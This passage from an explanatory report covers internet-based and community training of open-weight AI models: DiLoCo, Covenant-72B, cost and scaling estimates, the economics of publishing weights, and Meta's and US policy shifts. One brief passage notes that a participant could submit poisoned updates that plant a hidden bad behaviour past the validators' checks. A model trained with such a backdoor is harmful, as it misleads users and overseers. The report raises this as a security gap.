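If α is 1, the new model is the average of all the participants' models. DiLoCo also uses momentum, so each update includes part of the updates from earlier rounds.

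Each exchange transfers as much data as before, but there are far fewer exchanges. With 500 steps per round, the 10-billion-parameter example needs 250 exchanges instead of 125,000, and the waiting time falls from 42 years to 31 days. Using 8 bits per number instead of 32 reduces the wait to about eight days.

Douillard and colleagues found that training with DiLoCo across eight participants worked as well as ordinary training, with 500 times less communication. Later experiments were less favourable, because the copies of the model drift apart while they train separately, and averaging them loses some of what they have learned. Based on these experiments, Epoch AI estimates that going from one participant to eight reduces performance as much as cutting the training compute by a factor of 1.5. Nobody has tested DiLoCo with anywhere near 10,000 participants, but if the loss keeps growing at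 that rate, a run of that size would need six times as much compute as ordinary training to produce an equally good model.

### Models trained over the internet

The table covers the best-known runs. Start-ups organised all of them, so they are not strictly community-built, although outsiders supplied much of the hardware. The MMLU scores come from the paper *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026), which tested all three base models in the same way, without examples in the prompt.

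| Run | Organiser | Starting point | Training | Machines | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (10 billion parameters) | Prime Intellect | From scratch | 1 trillion tokens | Up to 14 servers with 112 H100s | 32.7 |
| Consilience (40 billion) | Nous Research | From scratch | 1.2 trillion tokens | Approved participants on the Psyche network | 24.2 |
| Covenant-72B (72 billion) | Covenant AI | From scratch | 1.1 trillion tokens | Up to 20 participants at a time, each with at least eight B200s | 67.1 |
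| INTELLECT-2 (32 billion) | Prime Intellect | Alibaba's QwQ-32B | Reinforcement learning only | Over 800 machines | – |

Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-1 used DiLoCo with 100 steps per round and 8-bit numbers. In each round, the servers trained for about 38 minutes and then took 8.3 minutes to synchronise, so they spent 82% of the time computing. Epoch AI estimates that the model would score about 98 on its capabilities index, compared with 150 for GPT-5. A Qwen coding model with only 1.5 billion parameters, trained with about as much compute, scores similarly to INTELLECT-1.

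Consilience used almost five times as much compute as INTELLECT-1 but did worse on all seven tests that Lidin and colleagues ran, and its MMLU score is no better than guessing. The comparison may be unfair because they tested a saved copy from Consilience's first run and describe the project as ongoing. The two models were also trained on different text, so the results don't show whether the Psyche network's method caused the lower scores.

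Covenant-72B is the strongest evidence that training over the internet can work. Its participants exchanged updates every 30 steps and compressed them heavily. They divided the updates into blocks of 4,096 numbers and sent only the 64 largest in each block, with 2 bits for the value and 12 bits for its position:

64 × (2 + 12) / 4,096 ≈ 0.22 bits per parameter

This is 146 times less than sending every number at 32 bits. Each participant kept what it had not sent and added most of it to the next update, so small changes could build up until they were large enough to send.

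Lidin and colleagues report that each round had 20 minutes of computing and an average of 70 seconds of communication, so the chips were busy 94.5% of the time. They say this assumes download speeds of at most 500 megabits per second and upload speeds of at most 110. But with 20 participants, each would have to upload about 2 gigabytes and download 37, which would take about 12 minutes at those speeds and leave the chips busy only 62% of the time. The connections must have been considerably faster, unless the limits applied to each chip rather than each server.

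The resulting base model is about as good as Llama 2 70B, which Meta released in July 2023. It scored higher than Llama 2 on MMLU (67.1 to 65.6) but lower on HellaSwag, the common-sense test (80.6 to 84.3). Covenant-72B was trained on about half as many tokens, but its developers could use web text filtered with newer methods. They then fine-tuned it into a chatbot that answers 67.4% of MMLU questions correctly, slightly below the 70.0% OpenAI reported for GPT-3.5. By that test alone, it was more than three years behind closed models when it came out in March 2026.

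INTELLECT-2 provides little evidence about whether volunteers could build a model from scratch, because Alibaba had already done the pretraining and much of the post-training. Its successor, INTELLECT-3, also started from another company's model, Z.ai's GLM-4.5-Air, and Prime Intellect trained it in a single data centre.

### Memory, unreliable machines and cheats

DiLoCo reduces communication, but every participant still needs enough memory for a complete copy of the model and the running averages that the training algorithm keeps for each weight. Xu and colleagues report that a saved copy of the larger Apertus model takes up 1.2 terabytes with this extra information and 132 gigabytes without it. The graphics card in a good gaming computer has a few tens of gigabytes of memory. Covenant AI therefore required participants to have at least eight B200 GPUs, and a server with eight of them costs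 several hundred thousand dollars.

Pluralis, another start-up, splits the model itself, so that each machine holds only some of its layers. The machines must pass intermediate results to each other at every step, which creates a lot of traffic. According to Epoch AI, Pluralis found a way to make these results up to 100 times smaller and used it to train an 8-billion-parameter model. It also trained one with 7.5 billion parameters on a network of volunteers. Splitting the model would let owners of ordinary graphics cards take part, but Pluralis has demonstrated this only for fairly small models.

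Machines that fail or drop out are less of a problem. Covenant AI kept an average of 24.4 participants active, more than it needed, so that others could replace those who left. An average of 16.9 had their updates included in each round. Participation was still lower than planned, so the team had to extend its training schedule to reach the intended number of tokens.

Open participation also attracts people who want the reward without doing the work. In Covenant AI's system, a validator applies a participant's update to the model and checks whether the model then predicts a small sample of text better. Each participant has its own assigned text. If an update improves predictions on random text more than on the assigned text, the participant probably copied it from someone else and gets a negative score. The system scales down unusually large updates so that no single participant can dominate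 the average.

These checks can catch laziness and crude sabotage, but they are probably weaker against subtler attacks. Someone could submit updates that improve ordinary predictions while also teaching the model a hidden bad behaviour, which a test of general prediction would have trouble detecting. Lidin and colleagues don't report testing the checks against such an attacker.

### Who pays the contributors

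Covenant AI rewards its participants through Bittensor, a network with its own cryptocurrency. *Common Risk Factors in Decentralized AI Subnets* (2026) explains that Bittensor issues new currency to projects and divides each project's share between those who do the work (41%), those who check it (41%) and the project's owner (18%). If a contributor's chip costs $2 an hour, the network therefore has to issue almost $5 worth of currency an hour to cover it. Somebody also has to buy that currency, and if its price falls, contributors have less reason to stay.

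Paying contributors this way makes the hardware easier to find but doesn't make it cheap. The chips cost as much as they would in a data centre, and the checking and slower communication add to the cost. Pooling saves money only if people donate their computing power or offer chips that would otherwise sit idle. Volunteers have donated a lot of computing power to science, but owners of modern AI chips can usually rent them out instead.

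### How far it could scale

Epoch AI found in December 2025 that the largest models trained over the internet had used about a thousandth as much compute as the largest frontier models. But the compute used for such projects had grown 600,000-fold since 2020, or about 20-fold a year, compared with fivefold a year at the frontier. If both trends continued, internet-trained models would catch up in about five and a half years.

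More recent growth looks slower. Training INTELLECT-1, reported in December 2024, took about 6 × 10^22 operations. Covenant-72B, reported 15 months later, took eight times as many, or 4.8 × 10^23 by the rule of thumb. That is about fivefold growth per year, no faster than at the frontier. Two runs are too few to establish a trend, but the average since 2020 includes the early years, when the first projects were tiny and easy to outgrow.

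The existing networks are also smaller than they may appear. Epoch AI put the speed of Templar, Covenant AI's network, at 9 × 10^17 operations per second. The details in Lidin and colleagues' report imply much less. With 16.9 contributors, a round covers about 200 million tokens, so 1.1 trillion tokens take 5,500 rounds of 21 minutes each, or 81 days. Dividing the compute by that time gives

4.8 × 10^23 operations / 81 days ≈ 7 × 10^16 operations per second

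The part of Alps that trained Apertus was about 18 times as fast.

Epoch AI estimated how large such a network might become by looking at earlier projects that pooled computers. Folding@home, in which volunteers simulated the movement of proteins, reached 2.43 × 10^18 operations per second at its peak. At that speed, a 100-day training run would total about 2 × 10^25 operations, as many as were used to train GPT-4. Bitcoin's network, whose members earn money, has about $30 billion of equipment. The same investment in AI chips could support a training run of 3 × 10^27 operations, more than had been used to train any model at the time of the analysis.

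Based on these comparisons, Epoch AI suggests that training runs over the internet could grow by a factor of 50 to 5,000, and that their rapid growth could last another three to six years. It still doesn't expect them to catch up with the frontier this decade. The upper end seems optimistic, because Bitcoin pays its members for work that anyone can verify with little computation, while checking a training update takes a lot. A training network would also have to compete for chips with AI companies that can pay more.

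### What the optimists get right

Pluralis' *Decentralized Training Looms* argues that no core technical obstacle prevents volunteers from training models together, even though internet connections are 100 to 1,000 times slower than those inside a data centre. Pluralis has a commercial interest in this claim, but Epoch AI, which does not, largely agrees. Covenant-72B, a 72-billion-parameter model, also supports the claim, since its developers trained it with participants they had not selected in advance.

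Epoch AI estimates that the world has AI chips equivalent to 15.7 million H100s, and the largest data centre has less than 2% of them. If owners contributed a small fraction of the total during idle hours, together they could supply more computing power than any of the public machines. But much of this hardware belongs to large technology companies, which have little reason to lend it to a competitor.

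The leading AI companies can use the same techniques. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes how a developer could spread one very large training run over a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart, so that no single place has to supply all the electricity. A company that owns every site can lay fast cables between them and doesn't have to guard against participants who cheat. Better methods for training across distant sites therefore help these companies too, perhaps more than they help open projects.

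For outsiders, reinforcement learning is probably a better use of pooled machines than pretraining. Most of its computing power goes to generating attempts at problems, as Ai2 found, and machines can do this without exchanging gradients. In INTELLECT-2, scattered machines generated the attempts with a slightly outdated copy of the model, while a smaller group of machines trained the model. Epoch AI reports that the scattered machines supplied four times as much compute as the training group.

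This could have helped Ai2, which ran out of computing power for Olmo 3.1 Think. A volunteer with a single H100 could have generated attempts for it, since the model's weights fit on one chip. The volunteer would have to download each new 64-gigabyte copy of the weights, which takes about 17 minutes at 500 megabits per second. Anyone organising such a network would still need a base model, a fast cluster to update the weights and enough good problems for the model to attempt.

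## Money, staff and the reasons to publish weights

Volunteers with spare chips could improve a base model, but someone first has to pay the large sum needed to train it. Open-source software rarely needs so much money upfront. Thousands of programmers built Linux, the operating system on most of the world's servers, each adding a little to what already existed. Many people expected open AI to grow the same way.

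### Why Linux's method does not carry over

The legal scholar Benkler, in *Coase's Penguin, or, Linux and the Nature of the Firm*, explains when large groups can build something without managers or wages. The work must split into separate parts, many of them small, and the results must be easy to combine. P2P Foundation's *Coase's Penguin* adds that many people must own the necessary equipment.

Linux meets these conditions. Someone whose printer doesn't work can write the missing code in a few evenings on an ordinary computer. Once a maintainer has checked the code and added it to the system, everyone with that printer benefits. The printer's manufacturer has a reason to pay its staff to do the same. Tan, Vincent and colleagues (2025), in *If open source is to win, it must go public*, point out that salaries and sponsorship often support what looks like volunteer work.

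A training run requires one large payment before anyone benefits. A group with a tenth of the necessary money can train a weaker model, but nine other groups can't simply add their tenths to it later. Programmers can usually combine their separate corrections to Linux, but nobody has a reliable way to merge separate improvements to the same weights. Few organizations control the equipment, and models become outdated quickly, while Linux still contains code from decades ago.

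*Competing for the Future of AI* (Jamison and Yu, 2026) describes another difference. Contributors to Linux improve Linux itself, but people who build on an open-weight model mostly produce fine-tuning data, applications and experience. The model's owner can use these to improve the next model, which it may or may not publish.

Some of the work is easy to divide among many people. Volunteers chose BLOOM's sources language by language, wrote prompts for its post-training and built the standard testing software. Community projects can also compete where models are small. Tan and colleagues report that CLAP, an audio model from the nonprofit LAION, had 14 million monthly downloads in January 2026. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B had 6 million, Pythia 900,000 and the smaller Olmo 3 model 170,000. LAION had access to public supercomputers, which were large enough for models of that kind.

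### Anyone can sell what the maker paid for

Economists call something a public good if one person's use leaves no less for others and nobody can stop others from using it. Weights under a permissive licence come close to this, which makes it hard to earn back the cost of training:

1. The developer pays for the training before it sells anything.
2. Anyone can download the weights and sell access to the model, paying only the cost of running it.
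3. These sellers compete, so the price falls towards the running cost.
4. The developer can't charge much more than they do, so it recovers little of what it spent on training.

A closed developer is the only source of its model, so it can charge well above the running cost until a rival offers something as good.

Bengio and colleagues put the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars. Fireworks, a company that sells access to open models, handles over 40 trillion tokens a day, according to SemiAnalysis. At a hypothetical margin of 10 cents per million tokens, it would earn $4 million a day, or $300 million in 75 days. It would have to pay the models' makers only if their licences required it.

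Tan and colleagues call open models "impure public goods" because the weights are free but running them requires chips. Chip owners can turn away anyone who doesn't pay, so they collect most of the money.

Open models also earn little money in total. In *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, Nagle and Yue (2025) studied OpenRouter, a service that handles about 1% of the world's spending on running AI models. MIT Sloan reports that closed models accounted for almost 80% of the tokens and nearly 96% of the revenue there between May and September 2025.

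Usage has grown since then, but revenue doesn't seem to have kept up. Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI* gives figures for June 2026 from Vercel, a cloud company that passes requests to many models. Open-weight models handled 29% of the tokens for less than 4% of the spending. Customers therefore paid at least ten times as much per token for the other models:

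(96% / 71%) / (4% / 29%) ≈ 10

Open-weight models handled 56% of Vercel's tokens by August, according to *Open-weight models are the hottest thing in AI* (Gillin, 2026). Open models are priced lower than closed ones partly because many are cheaper to run. But low prices also leave their developers little money to build the next model, while SemiAnalysis estimates Anthropic's revenue at over $65 billion a year.

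Jamison and Yu used Hugging Face data to estimate what companies gain from openness. They found that the immediate benefits cover less than half of the immediate costs, and inferred that companies expect later gains from better models and more users to cover the rest. Their method assumes that companies rationally choose how open to be, so it can estimate the gains companies expect but not whether they will receive them.

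### MosaicML and Stability AI

MosaicML, which made the open model MPT-7B, earned its money by helping other companies train their own models. In June 2023, seven weeks after MPT-7B came out, the data company Databricks agreed to buy MosaicML for $1.3 billion. MosaicML's investors did well, but Databricks would now decide whether the team published anything. Databricks released one large open-weight model, DBRX, in March 2024.

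Stability AI, which had supported EleutherAI, had more trouble. It was best known for Stable Diffusion, an image generator that people could run on their own computers without paying the company. *Forbes* reported in 2024 that Stability had been on course to spend $99 million on computing in 2023 and earn $11 million. Its founder, Emad Mostaque, resigned in March 2024, and several of the researchers behind Stable Diffusion left around the same time. New investors rescued the company that June.

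### Ai2 loses its leaders

Ai2 is a nonprofit that depends on donors. On 12 March 2026, it announced that its chief executive, Ali Farhadi, was leaving. Its board chair, Bill Hilf, told GeekWire that Farhadi wanted to do research at the largest scale, where companies spend billions of dollars a year on computing. Hilf said it was "really hard to do extreme-scale model work inside of a nonprofit", and that the board had to consider whether keeping pace with those companies was the best use of donated money.

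Later that month, GeekWire reported that Microsoft was hiring Farhadi and three colleagues for its Superintelligence team. The three were Hanna Hajishirzi, who had helped lead Olmo and Ai2's programme with Nvidia and the NSF; Ranjay Krishna, who had led Molmo, Ai2's family of models that handle images; and Sophie Lebrecht, who had been chief operating officer.

Ai2's main donor was also changing how it funded the institute. The Fund for Science and Technology, a $3.1 billion foundation set up under the instructions of Ai2's late founder, Paul Allen, had given Ai2 yearly funding for its general work. People familiar with the matter told GeekWire that Ai2 would have to apply for money project by project, and that the foundation would probably favour practical uses of AI over new foundation models. The foundation replied that Ai2's mission was unchanged and that it was still developing its own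 plans.

The foundation could hardly have closed the gap alone. If it spends 5% of its money each year, a common rate for foundations, it has about $155 million a year for AI, bioscience and the environment together. Based on Josh You's estimate for the third quarter of 2026, its entire $3.1 billion would cover about four weeks of Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure.

Ai2 continued its work after the departures. In March it had about 200 staff and full funding for its 2026 programmes, and it has since released Olmicro. But it lost people who knew how to run a large open project, and Hilf said that few candidates have both the scientific and nonprofit experience he wanted in a new chief executive.

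### What the large labs can offer

In 2025, *The New York Times* reported that Meta had offered Matt Deitke, a 24-year-old researcher, about $250 million over four years. Deitke had led work on Molmo at Ai2. The offer was about 90 times the estimated $2.75 million cost of chip time for Olmo 3.

Few researchers get offers like that, but a nonprofit can't afford ordinary pay at the leading labs either. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in late 2025 that OpenAI's stock awards averaged about $1.5 million per employee that year. Matching those awards for 200 people would cost Ai2 $300 million a year, about ten times the yearly budget of its programme with Nvidia and the NSF.

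Researchers leave for computing power as well as pay, because anyone who wants to train the largest models has to work somewhere with enough chips. Farhadi apparently left for this reason. Community projects also train people whom companies then hire. For example, two of EleutherAI's leading members joined OpenAI.

Staff at the leading labs also now work with much more help from AI. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) reports that the company's median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, which comes to $576,000 over 240 working days. At that rate, a team of 50 would need about $29 million a year, almost the yearly budget of Ai2's programme. OpenAI's own costs are presumably lower than its list prices, and its staff can use models it hasn't released.

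Outside teams can buy access to the best public models, but the makers ban using them to build competitors. A community project that strictly followed this ban would have to rely on open-weight models for help with its code and experiments. If AI tools keep speeding up research, as OpenAI expects, the difference in tools could come to matter as much as the difference in pay.

### Who still pays, and why

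Some companies publish weights because it helps them sell something else. Lambert describes this as commoditising a complement. Complements are products that people use together, such as cars and petrol, and when one gets cheaper, people buy more of the other. Free models increase demand for chips and cloud services.

Nvidia is the clearest example. It publishes the Nemotron models and pays for half of Ai2's programme, and Gillin reports that it bought Hugging Face for nearly $13 billion in September 2026. Nvidia is better off with thousands of companies running their own models than with a few giant customers, some of which design their own chips. Hugging Face, which helped to organise BLOOM, now belongs to Big Tech.

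Cloud companies have a similar motive. CoreWeave lent EleutherAI its chips, and Together AI led the RedPajama project. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) notes that Alibaba publishes many of its Qwen models and charges customers to run them on its cloud. By August 2026, people had published more than 150,000 modified versions of Qwen models on Hugging Face.

Publishing weights has also won Chinese developers customers abroad. A Western company that would not send its data to a server in China can run a Chinese model on its own machines. Mozilla counted eight open-weight models among the ten most used on OpenRouter in August, seven of them Chinese. In the same month, DeepSeek raised its price for generated text by a factor of 2.3 to 4.6, which suggests that it now wants revenue as well as popularity.

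Investors fund start-ups such as Mistral hoping that customers will pay for services and custom models. Mistral raised €1.7 billion in September 2025, most of it from ASML, the Dutch company that makes machines for printing chips. But investors eventually want a return, and Mistral now restricts who may sell access to its largest open-weight model.

Governments mostly want to avoid depending on foreign companies. Lambert expects open models to be the only realistic way for most countries to begin. The European Commission's *Europe's Open-Source AI Landscape* describes 19 EU-funded AI Factories, which give start-ups and small businesses free computing time. Tilde, a small Latvian company, used such public computing to train a 30-billion-parameter model. Tan and colleagues argue, however, that Europe has so far split its public computing among separate projects for separate languages, leaving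 none with enough for a frontier model.

Most of these motives are reasons to publish weights and little else. A cloud company gains customers when people can run a model, but releasing the training data attracts few more and exposes the company to lawsuits. Nvidia releases more than most companies, but fully open models still depend mainly on governments and donors for funding. The groups with the most money have the least reason to pay for full openness, which may be much of why community-built models trail the leading closed models by more than company-made open-weight models do.

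### Meta closes its models and opens them again

A company that publishes weights for business reasons may stop when those reasons change. Meta's Llama models were the best open-weight models for much of 2023 and 2024, but Llama 4 disappointed users. In June 2025, Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of the data company Scale AI and hired Scale's chief executive to lead a new laboratory.

In April 2026, the laboratory released its first model, Muse Spark, without publishing the weights. *Life After Llama* reports that it led on some health and image benchmarks but fell short in coding and agentic work. Mark Zuckerberg promised that some later Muse models would be open, according to Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026).

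Meta changed course again in August. It launched Muse Spark 1.2 as a closed model, then five days later promised to publish its weights (Patience, 2026, *Meta Reopens Its Models*). That same day, it also released Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model, under the Apache 2.0 licence. Zuckerberg argued in an accompanying essay that a handful of companies should not control powerful AI. *Meta embraces open-source AI models again* (Nolan, 2026) suggests that Meta may also have wanted to regain momentum after its models fell short of its rivals'.

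Meta released the weights of Muse Spark Open on 15 October. *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) lists seven platforms that sell access to the model, including Fireworks and Together AI. The licence has commercial limits, and Lambert says it requires companies that sell access to make a separate agreement with Meta once their revenue passes $20 million. Kimi K3's licence has a similar clause. Such terms let a developer recover some of its costs from hosts, but they also make the model less open.

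AiSeek's *Meta Releases Muse Spark Open* (2026) reports that Meta released Muse Wonder three days before Muse Spark Open and said that Muse Spark Open was the weaker model. Meta has therefore returned to publishing weights, but not those of its best model.

Alibaba has done much the same for longer. It published smaller models but kept its Qwen2.5-Max closed in January 2025, and did the same that September with Qwen3-Max, which has over a trillion parameters. Jamison and Yu cite research by Habibi that found companies may have less reason to publish a model the closer it is to the frontier. A company gives up little by releasing a trailing model, which would have few buyers as a closed product, but a lot by releasing a leading one.

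Kimi K3.1 Pro is a partial exception, since Moonshot published the weights of its best model within two weeks of offering it through an API. But the model was 64 days behind the frontier at the time. If Moonshot took the lead, it would have the same reason as OpenAI to keep the weights private. Some of the gap between open and closed models may persist however good open developers become, because those who catch up tend to stop publishing their weights.

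### The American debate on restricting open weights

Governments can also change what companies publish. The US Commerce Department considered putting several Chinese AI laboratories on its Entity List in 2025, according to *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026). Listing them would have required American companies to get a government licence to use their technology. In July 2026, after Kimi K3 came out, officials were again considering ways to discourage use of Chinese models, including limits on government purchases and security warnings.

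Nvidia, Meta, Palantir and other companies signed an open letter on 24 July calling for the United States to build a "strong, open ecosystem" of its own (Chow, 2026, *Nvidia, Palantir, Meta warn about ‘premature restrictions’ of open-weight models*). Several signatories sell chips or services that open models need, so they weren't neutral. *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (Brookings, 2026) similarly argues that rules penalising open-weight models would favour closed American ones and leave leadership in open models to other countries.

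In August, the administration left open-weight models out of its voluntary pre-release review system for new models. Mitchell (2026) reports in *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* that officials told companies they might add open-weight models later. By mid-October, no Chinese developer of open-weight models had been placed on the Entity List over distillation. Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, describes a narrower response of procurement bans, technical defences against distillation and support for American competitors.

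A ban would have hurt community-built models in the United States too. Without Chinese teacher models, projects like Olmo would have to use weaker open ones or get permission from closed companies.

### Is the gap a funding choice?

In August 2025, Lambert launched the ATOM Project (short for American Truly Open Models), which called for American laboratories with at least 10,000 leading chips to build open models. At the price assumed for Olmo 3, the chips would cost

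10,000 chips × 8,760 hours × $2 ≈ $175 million a year

The amount Meta paid for its stake in Scale AI would cover this cost for about 80 years, so the lack of such a laboratory seems to be a choice.

It is possible to estimate roughly what the money would buy. At the speed Ai2 achieved with Olmo 3, 10,000 H100s would perform about 1.2 × 10^26 operations a year. If 82% went to exploratory work, as in Ai2's estimate, the rest would allow a final run of about 2.1 × 10^25 operations, 19 times as many as Olmo 3 took. By the shared-methods formula, this is worth

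ln 19 / ln 27 ≈ 0.9 years, or 11 months

Olmo 3.1 trailed closed models by 15 to 18 months. With that much compute, it might have trailed by only four to seven months, compared with six for Kimi K2.5. This estimate assumes that the team could also have found enough good data and staff. Apertus shows that compute alone doesn't guarantee a strong model.

Mozilla also argues for more investment, mostly in the software around the models. It reports that 79% of developers use open models but only 51% have put them into production, compared with 63% for closed models. It attributes much of the difference to missing tools and support. Investment in tools would help people use existing open models, but it wouldn't fund the training of a stronger one.

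Tan and colleagues want governments to treat AI as public infrastructure, like roads or libraries, and to pay for data, post-training and running models as well as pretraining. They mention proposals for international bodies modelled on Airbus, the European aircraft maker, and CERN, the physics laboratory. They respond to the objection that public projects are slow and wasteful by saying that public institutions also produced GPS and the internet, and that governments could redirect some of what they already spend on AI.

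The main weakness of the funding argument is that one payment isn't enough. With the leading labs' compute growing 4.5 times a year, a project with a fixed number of chips would fall further behind each year by

ln 4.5 / ln 27 ≈ 0.46 years, or about five and a half months

After two years, it would be as far behind as it was before the ATOM cluster. Newer chips would slow the decline, but the budget would still have to grow quickly to keep the lag constant. Closed companies can pay for that growth out of revenue and investment. A government or foundation has to find the money again every year, for a product that competitors can use for free.

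Meta's experience is another reason for caution. It had far more money than the ATOM Project asked for, but Llama 4 and the first Muse Spark still fell short of the leading models. A strong open model requires both money and good decisions by the people who spend it.

How a government spends the money matters too. Xu and colleagues built a mathematical model of a developer that chooses its price and how open to be, and a customer that adapts the developer's AI model for its own users. They found that a small subsidy for using the AI model can benefit everyone. In some cases, though, the developer raises its price by more than the subsidy and becomes less open, leaving customers worse off. Nobody has tested this prediction on real subsidies, but it is a reason to pay for training open models rather than for using them, at least where one developer can set the price. If the funder also required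 the developer to publish the weights, data and code, the developer couldn't take the money and then close the model.
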